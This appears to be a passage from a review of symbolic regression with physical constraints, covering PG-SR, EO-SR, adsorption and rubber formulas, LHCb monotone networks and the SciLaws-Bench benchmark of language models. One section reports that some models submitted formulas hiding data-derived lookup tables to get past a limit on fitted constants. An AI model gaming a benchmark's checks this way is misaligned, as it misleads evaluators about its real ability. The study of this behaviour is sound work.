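| Task | PySR | LLM-SR | LaSR | DrSR | PG-SR |
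|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* growth | 0.710 | 0.0122 | 0.100 | 0.223 | 0.0016 |
| Stress in aluminium | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.141 | 0.046 |
| Reaction rate | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Oscillator 1 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0097 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Oscillator 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0104 | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

PG-SR has the lowest error on every task, including on new data from conditions like those in the training data. Its formula for Oscillator 2 matches the true law almost exactly, but its formulas for the other three synthetic tasks differ from the true laws in at least some terms.

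These differences matter more on some tasks than on others. On the reaction-rate task, both PG-SR and PySR predict almost perfectly, and PySR does so without any priors. Most methods make errors large enough to matter only on the *E. coli* and aluminium tasks. The aluminium data are real measurements without a known law, and the test on them is easier than its name suggests. Xiao and colleagues held out the data at 200 °C, but the experiments run from 20 to 300 °C, so a model only has to predict between temperatures it has seen.

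On the *E. coli* task, much of the improvement over PySR comes from using a language model. LLM-SR has no checker, yet its extrapolation error is 58 times smaller than PySR's. PG-SR's error is about eight times smaller still. Besides the checker, PG-SR adds a warm-up, notes on earlier attempts and an analysis of errors, any of which could help even without constraints.

This kind of feedback can be valuable on its own. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose terms for a formula. Their method measures how much the error on held-out data would grow without each term, then keeps the six most useful. It has no constraint checker, but on average it outperformed the methods they compared it with on LLM-SRBench, which also supplied the five tasks for PG-SR.

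A better test of the constraints is to add them to an existing method without changing its search. Xiao and colleagues did this by adding PG-SR's checker and growing penalty to PySR and LLM-SR. Both methods extrapolated better than before but still worse than PG-SR. This is the paper's most direct evidence that constraints help, although the paper shows the size of the improvement only in a graph.

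The choice of language model also mattered more than Xiao and colleagues suggest. They describe PG-SR's performance with Llama-3.3-70B as comparable on most tasks, but on Oscillator 2 its extrapolation error was 7.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than 8,000 times the error with GPT-4o-mini. On that task, PG-SR with Llama did slightly worse than LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini.

Each of these results is the best of several runs, which can hide how often a method fails. The most successful search in the resistor experiment found an acceptable formula in 32% of its runs. If the researchers had reported only the best of five runs, it would have appeared to succeed 85% of the time, since 1 − 0.68⁵ = 0.85. Xiao and colleagues do not say how many runs they made or whether they chose the best by its error on the training data or on the test data. Choosing by extrapolation error would make every method look better than it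 would be in practice, where that error is unknown. The ranking also comes from only five tasks and one research team, so it is hard to know how well it would apply elsewhere.

### Discarding violators outright

To find out what each part of PG-SR contributes, Xiao and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the *E. coli* task. In one version, they replaced the growing penalty with a hard constraint, so the program discarded from the start every formula that failed the checker.

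| Version | NMSE, familiar conditions | NMSE, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.00132 | 0.00159 |
| Violators discarded | 0.00128 | 0.298 |
| No warm-up | 0.00570 | 0.0509 |
| No refinement | 0.0875 | 0.191 |

With the hard constraint, the error under familiar conditions was slightly lower than with the full method, but the extrapolation error was almost 190 times as large. Hard filtering did not prevent the poor extrapolation that the constraints were meant to rule out, even though the resulting formula passed the checker and fitted the data very well.

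The priors for this task allow such a formula. They require growth to have a single peak as temperature varies and to decline more sharply on the hot side, but they do not specify how sharply. Two formulas can satisfy both rules and agree closely over the measured temperatures, yet predict very different growth outside that range. The checker may also have missed violations, since the printed version tests a formula only at the inputs that the rest of the program supplies.

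It is less clear why the growing penalty did so much better. Xiao and colleagues argue that discarding violators reduces the variety of formulas and blocks search paths that pass through invalid ones. This could explain a poor result in general, but a search that got stuck should also have fitted the familiar conditions worse, and this one did not. Perhaps the early violators led the full method to a different kind of formula that happened to extrapolate well. The difference could also be luck, because if several formulas fit the familiar conditions equally well, a search may return a different one from run to run. A single comparison on one data set can't distinguish luck from a real effect.

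LLM-SR adds to the doubt because it has no checker, yet its extrapolation error on the same task was 0.0122, lower than that of all three reduced versions of PG-SR. Two of those versions, the one without refinement and the one without warm-up, still had the checker and the growing penalty. So on this task, having a checker was not enough to make a method extrapolate better than one without it.

Earlier experiments also found that soft constraints can work better than hard ones. In the noise-free results of Haider and colleagues, within the training range, one of the multi-goal programs had a lower error than the program that discarded models violating the constraints on 10 of 13 formulas, and tied on the other three. Outside the range, it was better on six functions, worse on six and tied on four. The soft constraints therefore improved the fit but made no consistent difference to extrapolation,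 whereas in PG-SR the fit stayed the same and extrapolation improved greatly. The programs differ in many other ways, so these results do not contradict the PG-SR result, but they are a reason not to generalise from it.

### Wrong priors, noise and scarce data

In another experiment on the *E. coli* task, Xiao and colleagues varied the quality of the priors. The full set gave the best results. A weak set, which specified only the correct optimum of 37 °C and pH 7, helped somewhat. A wrong set, with an optimum of 15 °C and pH 4, did about as well as using no priors.

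They attribute this robustness to the growing penalty, which lets the data keep their influence during the search. But this explanation fits poorly with the scoring rule, under which a false prior should do the most damage at the end. If the checker requires a peak at 15 °C, any formula that peaks at 37 °C violates the constraint and, in the last fifth of the search, ranks below every formula that passes.

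Several things could have prevented this. The search may have found few formulas that satisfied the wrong priors, so the formulas that violated them had few competitors. Or the checker may have enforced the optimum only weakly, since the single-peak test in the printed example, as written, cannot locate a peak. The share of formulas that failed the wrong checker would help distinguish these explanations, but Xiao and colleagues do not report it. Until someone reports it, it would be unwise to assume that a growing penalty protects a search from false priors.

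The noise experiment used Oscillator 1. Xiao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 to the recorded positions. Positions in the training data stay within about 0.65 of the equilibrium, so the largest standard deviation was about 15% of the widest displacement. As the noise increased, the other methods extrapolated much worse, while PG-SR's error rose only slightly.

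This is encouraging, because noise makes spurious fits likely. It also agrees with the results of Haider and colleagues, whose constrained methods compared more favorably when the data were noisy. But the experiment does not include PG-SR without its priors, so it can't separate the effect of the constraints from that of the rest of the method.

Xiao and colleagues also cut the training data in steps from 100% to 5%. PG-SR's extrapolation error rose slightly as the data fell to 50% and then hardly changed. They think the priors become the main constraint when data are scarce, leaving so few possible formulas that the amount of data no longer matters.

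Learning theory gives reason to hope for this result, but it may simply reflect how few adjustable constants PG-SR's formulas have, which is at most ten. If the data contain no noise, ten well-placed points can be enough to determine them, so 5% of a large data set may still be plenty. Using less data and adding noise at the same time would be a harder test. The resistor experiment did both, with ten noisy points, and even the best constrained search failed in 34 of its 50 runs.

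## Studies of laboratory measurements with no known equation

When the data come from a laboratory instead of a known equation, nobody can calculate a candidate formula's true error or count its correct terms. Researchers can still hold back measurements taken under some conditions and test how well the formula predicts them. They can also check the formula against the constraints, or use it for a practical purpose such as a simulation. Passing the constraints is weak evidence that the constraints helped, because a search that rewards formulas for passing a check will tend to return formulas that pass it.

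### Gas molecules on a surface

The binding curve x/(1 + x) is a simple case of the Langmuir isotherm, c₁p/(c₂ + p), which gives the amount of gas on a surface (the loading) at pressure p. Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, searched for such formulas in four historical data sets. They took three constraints on the loading f(p) from thermodynamics:

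- f(p) approaches 0 as the pressure approaches 0.
- The slope f′(p) stays finite as the pressure approaches 0.
- f′(p) ≥ 0 at every positive pressure.

The slope at zero pressure must be finite because it depends on the attraction between the surface and a single molecule. This excludes the Freundlich isotherm, c·p^(1/n), a well-known empirical formula whose slope at zero pressure is infinite when n is greater than 1.

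The checker used SymPy, a computer algebra program that calculates limits and derivatives exactly instead of sampling points. If SymPy ran out of time, the checker treated the formula as a violator. Fox and colleagues added the checker to two search programs, PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist. In PySR, each violation multiplied a formula's error by a penalty. The Bayesian Machine Scientist moves randomly among formulas and spends more time on the more probable ones. In that program, violating either of the first two constraints lowered a formula's prior probability, and the third constraint was not used.

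Discarding every formula that violated a constraint severely hindered both searches, because it removed the intermediate steps between good formulas. Fox and colleagues give no figures for this effect, but it agrees with the PG-SR result on *E. coli*. They therefore used soft constraints, which penalized violations instead. The table shows the share of generated formulas that met each constraint, without and with the penalties.

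| Data | Search | Zero loading at zero pressure | Finite slope | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen on mica | PySR | 2.2% → 10% | 33% → 41% | 46% → 59% |
| | Bayesian | 37% → 72% | 67% → 73% | 0.46% → 19% |
| Methane on mica | PySR | 4.1% → 5.7% | 48% → 54% | 61% → 62% |
| | Bayesian | 33% → 59% | 51% → 59% | 0.51% → 2.5% |
| Isobutane in silicalite | PySR | 3.4% → 5.5% | 65% → 56% | 68% → 58% |
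| | Bayesian | 24% → 36% | 46% → 36% | 0.45% → 1.3% |
| Nitrogen on a catalyst | PySR | 6.2% → 4.7% | 35% → 30% | 79% → 81% |
| | Bayesian | 16% → 85% | 92% → 92% | 0.09% → 2.4% |

The constraints helped most clearly on the nitrogen data from mica. PySR missed the Langmuir isotherm in eight runs without constraints but found it with them. The Bayesian search found it either way. On the methane data, PySR ranked a slightly longer formula above the isotherm. That formula has an extra constant in the numerator, so it predicts gas on the surface at zero pressure. The constraint penalty counted against it but did not outweigh its better fit.

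For the isobutane data, PySR returned (c₁p + c₂)/(c₃ + p), a Langmuir curve plus a constant, which gives a loading of c₂/c₃ at zero pressure. *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models* (2024) lists fits for isobutane in silicalite with and without the constant, and adding it cuts the squared error from 0.0467 to 0.0012. Chemists usually describe this system with two kinds of site, each with its own Langmuir curve. If one kind is already nearly full at the lowest measured pressure, its contribution looks like a constant in the data. In that case, the violation at zero pressure suggests that the formula lacks a second Langmuir term.

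With constraints, the Bayesian search generated the two-site formula, but poorly fitted constants made the formula's error about ten times as large as it should have been. PySR did not find the formula, and its penalties lowered the share of formulas that met the second and third constraints by about ten percentage points.

The catalyst data come from the paper that introduced BET theory, in which molecules pile up in layers. If x is the pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses, the BET loading is proportional to

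cx/((1 − x)(1 + (c − 1)x))

The loading rises with x until it becomes infinite at x = 1, and beyond that the formula gives negative values. The formula therefore conflicts with the third constraint only because the constraint covers every positive pressure, including those where the theory does not apply. If c is at least 1, the slope is positive even beyond x = 1, so a test of the slope alone would miss the jump from positive to negative loading.

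Neither search found the BET formula, with or without constraints. Fox and colleagues warn that badly matched constraints can hinder a search, and PySR's formulas met the first two constraints slightly less often with the penalties. But the third constraint can't explain why the Bayesian search missed BET, because that search never used it. BET satisfies the other two, but so do many other formulas that fit the data equally well.

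Checking every formula also made the searches about ten times slower, even though the program stored and reused earlier results. A faster option is to search without constraints and check only the best formulas at the end, but this can only remove inconsistent formulas, not guide the search toward better ones.

### A formula for rubber

Wu and colleagues tested EO-SR on Treloar's measurements of stretched rubber, a standard data set in the field. They ran the search on data from stretching in one direction and equally in two directions. They held out the data for pure shear, in which a sheet stretches in one direction while its width stays fixed.

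The most accurate formula had a mean squared error of 0.006. Wu and colleagues rejected it because it failed their convexity test, and chose one with an error of 0.008:

W = 0.031(3.75Ĩ₁ + Ĩ₂) + Ĩ₁/(77.9 − 1.05Ĩ₁)

Here W is the stored energy, and Ĩ₁ and Ĩ₂ are the two measures of deformation that a language model chose as inputs. The first part is the Mooney-Rivlin model, a standard formula for moderate stretching. The second part becomes infinite when a strip reaches about 8.8 times its original length, which represents the point where the rubber's long molecules are fully extended.

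The chosen formula predicted the pure-shear data well, with an error of 0.0048, but this required only interpolation. For a given Ĩ₁, Ĩ₂ in pure shear is larger than in one-way stretching and smaller than in two-way stretching, and the training data covered both kinds of stretching. Wu and colleagues also give no pure-shear error for the rejected formula, so the result does not show that the convexity test improved the prediction.

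### Whether the convexity test measures stability

Whether a function is convex depends on which variable is used as its input. The square root of q is concave in q, but if q is the square of a length, the square root is linear in that length.

The same thing happens with rubber, whose deformation engineers describe by a matrix F of nine numbers. The first invariant, I₁ = Ĩ₁ + 3, is the sum of their squares, so √I₁ is the length of F. The energy √I₁ fails a convexity test in I₁, although it is convex in F. The condition used in mechanics is therefore polyconvexity, which requires the energy to be a convex function of F, its cofactor matrix (which describes changes in area) and its determinant (which describes the change in volume).

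The rejected formula is a square root of this kind. After simplification it is

W = √(1.43·[exp(e^(0.01675 I₁) + 2.22) + (I₁ + I₂ − 1.01)/1.87])

For a fixed I₁, this is the square root of a linear function of I₂. It therefore curves downwards in I₂ and fails the test everywhere. But I₂ is the squared length of the cofactor matrix, so W is the square root of a sum of three squares:

1. a multiple of the length of F
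2. a multiple of the length of the cofactor matrix
3. a quantity, made up of the exponential and the constant, that is itself convex in F

The rejected formula, as printed, is polyconvex because the square root of a sum of squares of non-negative convex functions is always convex. The same argument shows that the formula is convex in the logarithms of the stretches. This property is known as Hill's inequality, a standard way of requiring that extra stress do positive work as the material deforms. The formula's true stress (force divided by the current cross-section) also rises when the material is stretched in one direction, from about 2 megapascals at three times the original length to 6 at five times and 20 at seven times.

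The chosen formula is also polyconvex, since it is convex in the two invariants and increases with both. So the test of Wu and colleagues distinguished between two formulas that are both stable by these standards. The chosen one may still be preferred because it is slightly shorter and its terms have a clear physical meaning.

*In search of constitutive conditions in isotropic hyperelasticity* (Wollner, Holzapfel and Neff, 2025) shows that polyconvexity does not guarantee stability either. It constructs a polyconvex energy for a compressible material whose true stress does not rise steadily as it stretches. Wollner and colleagues know of no energy function that satisfies both polyconvexity and their preferred condition on stress for every deformation. They also note that the second law of thermodynamics does not determine the form of the stored energy. The "thermodynamic consistency" that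 Wu and colleagues claim for convexity is therefore closer to an engineering criterion for well-behaved materials than to a law of nature.

### What the failed simulation tested

Wu and colleagues then simulated a notched strip of rubber as it stretched to three times its length. The simulation with the chosen formula ran to the end, while one with a standard Ogden model stopped early. The Ogden model had six adjustable constants and the lowest error on the training data, so the result shows that a model can fit its training data closely and still be useless in practice.

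The simulation failed because the rubber became too stiff near the clamps, not because the model lost convexity. The rubber's thickness there shrank to 0.157 of its original value, and a term in the Ogden model with an exponent of −3.18 made the stiffness too large for the solver to continue. A convexity test would not have ruled this out, because a convex model can still stiffen sharply under compression. A limit on stiffness over the range of stretches in the simulation would have been more relevant. The chosen formula might also fail such a limit, because its stiffness grows without bound near 8.8 times the original length.

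The direct test would have been to simulate the strip with the rejected formula, but Wu and colleagues report no such simulation.

### Switches and floors in a formula for aluminium

PG-SR's formula for aluminium looks like an engineering model, with separate rules for metal that springs back and metal that stays deformed. With rounded constants, strain ε and temperature T, it first calculates a yield stress Y, at which permanent deformation begins:

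Y = max(0.834(1 − 0.416T² − 0.388T³ − 0.102εT), 0.256)

The stress is then

- 36.5ε, if ε is at most Y/36.5
- Y(1 + 0.398z) − 0.444z², if ε is larger, where z = ε − Y/36.5

The variables must be in rescaled units, because if T were in degrees Celsius, the first expression for Y would already be far below zero at 20 °C.

Most parts of the formula correspond to a constraint. The straight line through zero gives almost no stress at small strain. The switch at Y/36.5 lets stress rise steeply at first and more slowly afterwards, without a jump. Nothing in the formula can divide by zero, so its output is always finite. Softening with heat is enforced more strictly, because Xiao and colleagues require every fitted constant to be zero or positive and tell the language model to write any minus signs into the formula. In a formula with this structure, heating can never raise the yield stress, regardless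 of the data used to fit it.

The floor of 0.256 keeps the yield stress from falling to zero at high temperatures. It takes effect at a rescaled temperature of about 0.94, above which the formula predicts no further softening. Xiao and colleagues write that the floor ensures physical consistency at high temperatures, but it applies only to the yield stress, and the term −0.444z² can still make the stress itself negative. When the floor is active, stress peaks at a strain of z = 0.11 and reaches zero at about z = 0.89, which breaks the rule that the metal can still carry a load at large deformation. The paper does not give the scale of z, so it is unclear whether any test reached that strain.

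The formula's NMSE was 0.015 under familiar conditions and 0.046 on the held-out data at 200 °C, a temperature between those in the training data. An NMSE of 0.046 corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the stresses. With Llama-3.3-70B in place of GPT-4o-mini, PG-SR's NMSE fell to 0.006 and 0.032, respectively. The drop of 0.014 at 200 °C is a little under half of the gap between PG-SR with GPT-4o-mini and PySR, whose NMSE was 0.077.

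It is also hard to know how much of the structure came from the constraints. The division into elastic and plastic behaviour is standard in textbooks on the strength of materials, so a language model could have proposed it without a checker.

### Monotone models in use

Monotone models are often used for credit scoring, partly because lenders have to explain their decisions. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020) found that decision trees with monotonic constraints outperformed a traditional scorecard by 7% on a standard measure of how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. But a scorecard is a much simpler model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

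A better documented case comes from the LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The experiment detects about 30 million proton collisions a second but can store only a small fraction of the data. Software called a trigger selects what to keep, and the rest is permanently lost. One of its tasks is to find particles containing a b quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. According to *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (2026), monotone neural networks replaced decision trees in this part of the trigger before the current period of data collection.

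*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two such networks. The smaller one has nine inputs, and its score can never fall as four of them increase. Three of these measure momentum perpendicular to the beam, and the fourth measures how clearly the particle tracks miss the collision point. This constraint is meant to keep unusual events that the training data do not contain, including possible signs of undiscovered particles. An ordinary network might reject a track that starts exceptionally far from the collision point just because the training data contain no similar track.

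The design, by Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams, guarantees monotonicity. It limits the network's sensitivity so that raising an input by 1 can change the output by at most λ, then adds λ times that input to the output. The sum therefore cannot fall as the input rises.

Delaney and colleagues compared the constrained network with an unconstrained one of the same size on simulated decays of a type absent from the training data. The constrained network kept more of the particles that had travelled unusually far and did about equally well on the others. At the very longest distances, it rejected some of the particles. The researchers attribute this to the inputs without a monotonicity constraint, whose values can look more like background in such events.

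LHCb also uses networks with only the limit on sensitivity to identify muons and electrons. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compared them with otherwise identical networks that were effectively unconstrained. The two performed identically in normal simulated conditions. When the researchers shifted two layers of the simulated muon detector by 20 mm in opposite directions, the constrained network still identified 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one. When the spread in electron energy was 30% wider than normal, the constrained network identified 81% of electrons and the unconstrained one 76%. This is unusually clear evidence that a constraint can help outside familiar conditions without reducing performance within them. However, 20 mm shifts are far larger than those expected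 in the experiment, and small distortions barely affected either network.

All these comparisons use simulated events, although the networks run in the real detector. Casais Vidal and colleagues report that theirs have been running stably in production, which shows that such networks are practical. Stable operation doesn't reveal how many interesting events the networks miss, because the trigger discards the events it rejects.

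### Several formulas for the same measurements

Fox and colleagues found that several formulas of similar complexity could fit their data about equally well and meet all the constraints. In the binding example, the exponential curve that levels off at 0.78 instead of 1 would pass all three of their tests, and only measurements at higher concentrations would reveal the error.

A checker that wrongly rejects the true law is even harder to detect, because there is no known law to test it on. The true law may be missing from the surviving candidates without any sign of this in the results. The conflict between BET theory and the third adsorption constraint is visible only because chemists already had the theory.

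Harder held-out data would help with both problems. Xiao and colleagues could have held out the hottest tests instead of those at 200 °C, and Wu and colleagues could have held out the largest stretches. Running the same search with and without constraints, then testing the resulting formulas on the held-out data, would show whether the constraints keep a formula accurate beyond the range of the measurements used to fit it.

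## A benchmark that scores fit and scientific validity separately

The laboratory studies covered only a few data sets each. SciLaws-Bench, which appeared in September 2026, has 118 problems in six disciplines, drawn from 381 scientific papers and about 8 million data points. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* describes the results for fourteen language models. Every formula gets one score for its fit to held-out data and another for its scientific validity, so readers can see how often the two agree.

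### Fit, validity and recovery

Each problem has two versions. In the first, the language model receives real data, analyses them with Python code for up to 30 turns and submits a formula. Its fit score is

fit = 1 − ½ · (error of the formula) / (error of the best published formula)

with negative values raised to 0. A formula that predicts the held-out data as well as the best published one scores 0.5, and a perfect formula scores 1. A formula with twice the published error scores 0, as does one with a thousand times the error. The error measure varies between problems. Where it is R², the error in the formula above is 1 − R², which is the NMSE.

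Some problems test predictions between the training inputs, and others test them beyond the measured range, in later years or under new conditions. In 52 of the problems, one formula must also fit several groups of data, with different constants for each group. For example, one task has 42 sets of readings of carbon dioxide on porous materials and tests the formula on new sets. GPT-5.5 tried the Langmuir isotherm and then chose the Tóth isotherm, which has one more constant, t:

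qbP/(1 + (bP)ᵗ)^(1/t)

Here P is the pressure, and t = 1 gives the Langmuir isotherm. The extra constant reduced the average training error from 0.26 to 0.11, and the formula's fit score was 0.53.

In the second version of each problem, the language model starts without data and chooses which inputs to measure in a simulator. The simulator follows a hidden law, which the researchers made by changing a published formula, for instance by adding a term. The score measures how much of the law's structure the model recovers, with 0.25 for the right variables or trend, 0.5 for the published part, 0.75 for the published part and most of the additions, and 1 for the complete law.

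### How a judge applies the rubric

The validity score comes from a rubric of yes-or-no requirements based on the source papers. Some requirements concern behaviour, such as monotonicity, bounds, limits, finite output and non-negative values. Others concern structure, such as dependence on a certain variable or the presence of a physically meaningful term. The rubric does not check how accurate the constants are, which affects the fit score.

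One of the less familiar requirements is separability. If a formula is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, then

f(a, c) − f(b, c) − f(a, d) + f(b, d) = 0

for any a and b in place of x and any c and d in place of y. A program can test this at a few points without knowing how the formula is written.

The judge is a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, that can write and run code. For each formula it follows these steps:

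1. Run the formula and read the rubric.
2. Build a grid for each input from its lowest to its highest observed value, holding the other inputs at their medians.
3. Calculate slopes, extremes and similar quantities on the grid, and read the formula's code where numbers cannot settle the question.
4. Record yes or no for each requirement, with a line of evidence.

The validity score is the share of requirements that the formula meets. Like other sampled checks that vary one input at a time, the check behind this score can miss violations. It also covers only the range of the data, so violations just outside that range don't lower the score.

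Scoring validity as the share of requirements met gives every requirement equal weight. A formula that meets six of seven scores 0.86, whether the one it fails is a minor correction term or a rule against negative concentrations. A score of 1 also does not mean that a formula is scientifically sound, because no rubric lists every principle that applies to a system.

To test the judge, five researchers with scientific training assessed 135 formulas without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with their majority on 92% of the 892 requirements. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

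κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.82, which implies that about 56% agreement would have occurred by chance. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge was at the bottom of the human range. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the majority vote of five experts is less erratic than a single expert's judgement.

There was disagreement on 8% of requirements, and the formulas averaged between six and seven requirements each. If disagreements are independent, about 42% of formulas have at least one. These disagreements matter little for an average over 118 problems but much more when comparing two formulas for the same problem.

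The experts' sample covered only nine of the fourteen language models. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models tested, but there is no sign that it favoured its own formulas, which had the second-lowest average validity.

### Why a scored checker needs a rule against lookup tables

A model can easily score well on both fit and validity without capturing a law. The plateau curve from the binding example fits the readings almost perfectly and meets all four conditions, yet it is little more than a table of values taken from those readings. With more readings, anyone could use isotonic regression to build a longer table of this kind for almost any rising quantity, and it would pass tests of monotonicity, bounds and finite output.

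SciLaws-Bench therefore limits the number of fitted constants, for example to eight in one single-input task. This limit is easy to evade because a formula submitted as Python code can contain an array of a hundred numbers under another name. So the judge also reads the code and looks for lookup tables derived from the data, stored averages, large arrays and other ways of exceeding the limit. If it finds any, the validity score for that problem is zero regardless of which other requirements the formula meets, but the fit score does not change.

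Much of the difference in overall validity scores between Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 comes from the rule against lookup tables, not from the scientific requirements. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke the rule on 11 of the 118 problems, Kimi K3 on eight and GPT-6 on one. On the remaining problems, average validity was 0.84 for both Kimi K3 and GPT-6 and 0.82 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How often the better fit is more valid

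The table shows average scores for seven of the fourteen language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since.

| Language model | Fit | Validity | Recovery of the hidden law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0.513 | 0.829 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.501 | 0.818 | 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.489 | 0.808 | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.474 | 0.787 | 0.477 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.461 | 0.746 | 0.504 |
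| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.440 | 0.813 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | 0.560 | 0.335 |

GPT-6 has the highest average on all three scores, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is clear only for recovery, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.089 to 0.197. The intervals for fit and validity both include zero.

Language models with better average fit also tend to have better average validity. The correlation across all fourteen models is 0.88, but it drops to 0.57 without GPT-4o-mini, which is much worse than the rest on both.

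Within a single problem, the connection is much weaker. Fourteen submissions to each of 118 problems make 10,738 pairs, and the researchers compared the 9,279 in which the fit scores differed. The formula with the better fit was also more valid in 53.6% of these pairs, counting equal validity as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the fit scores differed by at least 0.4, the figure rose to 66.4%. A difference of 0.4 is large, equivalent to the gap between a formula that matches the best published one and a formula with 1.8 times its error.

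The judge's occasional wrong verdicts and the treatment of ties both pull these figures towards 50%. Ties are probably common because the rubrics are short and most formulas meet most requirements. If half of the pairs tied, the better-fitting formula would be more valid in 57% of the others. If four fifths tied, it would be more valid in 68%. So when formulas differ in validity, fit may be a better guide than 53.6% suggests, but it is still far from reliable. This finding is stronger than the same result for training error would be, because fit was measured on data that the language models never saw.

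The language models were instructed to optimise the fit measure and were asked only in general terms for a physically reasonable formula. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when a search mainly optimises fit. It does not compare searches with and without the rubric, so it can't show whether enforcing the requirements would improve the formulas.

### An extra peak in gold and a wide spread for the proton

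One problem in the benchmark concerns the probability that a gold nucleus captures a neutron of a given energy. This probability has sharp peaks, called resonances. The strongest at low energy is at 4.9 eV, and laboratories use it to calibrate their measurements (*Neutron-induced cross sections*, 2019). The formula that best fit the benchmark's data failed the validity checks because it added another peak near 47 eV.

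The researchers call this resonance nonexistent. It is absent from the task's data, but gold does have it. *197Au(n,γ):res:tac* (Huang and Kang, 2016) lists a resonance at 46.6 eV from measurements at CERN. Its strength is 0.082 meV, compared with 8.5 meV for the one at 4.9 eV. The formula's visible peak is an error because the data have none there, but a rule that gold has no resonance at that energy would also be wrong.

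The opposite failure occurred on a problem about the proton's electric form factor, which describes how the proton's spread-out charge affects electron scattering. The task is to predict the ratio of this form factor to a standard approximation, given Q², the square of the momentum the electron transfers. The ratio starts at 1 and falls. The 37 training readings go up to Q² = 1.83, and the test runs from 2.07 to 5.85. Eight of the fourteen language models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity.

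The record of GPT-5.4-mini's attempt shows how this can happen. It fitted several formulas, with x standing for Q², whose training errors were all about 0.012 to 0.014:

| Formula | Output at 1.83 | Output at 5.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + ax + bx² + cx³) | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| (1 + ax)/(1 + bx + cx² + dx³) | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| (r + (1 − r)e^(−ax))/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.848 | 0.339 |
| exp(−ax − bx²) | 0.861 | 0.526 |
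| 1 − ax/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.840 | 1.024 |

A checker could reject the last formula because, with its fitted constants, it divides by zero at x = 2.35, just beyond the training data. The other four all start at 1, fall steadily and stay positive up to x = 5.85, so tests of those properties can't distinguish them, even though the largest prediction at x = 5.85 is six times the smallest.

GPT-5.4-mini submitted the third formula. It met every requirement and had a fit score of 0.436, the third-best of the fourteen. That corresponds to an error about 13% larger than that of the best published formula, which has eight constants.

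### Good predictions from the wrong law

Fit is also a poor guide to whether a language model can recover a law. Across problems, GPT-6's fit on the real data correlated at only 0.06 with its recovery of the hidden law.

GPT-5.5 fitted the real measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958 with a cubic trend and yearly cycles, which had less than half the error of the best published formula. In the simulated version, the hidden law was an exponential rise. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential during its analysis but submitted a quadratic, and scored 0.25 for recovery. The quadratic keeps rising from 1958 to 2026, so a monotonicity test on those years would accept it. But it falls before 1931 and gives about 397 parts per million for 1850, when the true level was about 285.

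The reverse happened with the refractive index of crystals. GPT-5.5 fully recovered the hidden law in the simulator, but on real data it submitted a different type of formula and scored only 0.21 for fit.

Both scores are harder to interpret because a language model may have memorized the published formula. The researchers tested this by naming the variables and asking for the formula without any data. On average, the fourteen language models reproduced the best published formula for 32% of the problems. All of them reproduced the same 11 formulas, including the Langmuir isotherm, and no model reproduced any of 46 others. A formula recalled from the literature is likely to pass a rubric based on the same literature, so a high validity score does not prove that a language model reasoned about the constraints.

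### Choosing among twenty candidates

Generating several formulas and keeping the best should help if the language model can identify the best one. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini produce 20 formulas for each problem with real data. It then picked a winner from each group of five, and an overall winner from those four. The researchers gave it the problem description, the training data and the code of each formula, but no fit or validity scores.

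In 60% of the groups, another formula was at least as good as the winner on both fit and validity and better on one of them. Among all 20 formulas, the overall winner had no such formula above it for 12.7% of the problems, compared with 9.6% for a formula picked at random.

A scientist in the same position could not use the fit score to choose a candidate, since it depends on measurements not used in the search. But most of the rubric needs no measured outputs, so a checker could apply that part to all 20 candidates before anyone chooses.

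## Equations that pass the checks and are still wrong

A checker removes candidate equations that break a constraint, but the ones that survive can still differ from each other and from the true law. Xiao and colleagues print the formula that PG-SR found for each of its five tasks, so we can examine these surviving equations one at a time.

### A reaction rate with the right equilibrium

For the reaction-rate task, PG-SR returned a tower of powers:

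dA/dt = A^E · (0.4579 − 0.1417·exp(A))

E = 0.9216 / (A^(A²) − 0.1439)^((A^(−0.8598) + 0.1417)^(A + 0.0136))

The factor A^E is positive at every positive concentration, so the sign of the bracket determines whether A rises or falls. The bracket decreases steadily and reaches zero at A = ln(0.4579/0.1417) = 1.173, the true equilibrium. The formula's slope there is −0.4579 × 1.173^0.835 = −0.523, which is also correct. Under this formula, A therefore provably returns to the right equilibrium from every positive starting concentration, and checking the same constraints more thoroughly would reveal no error.

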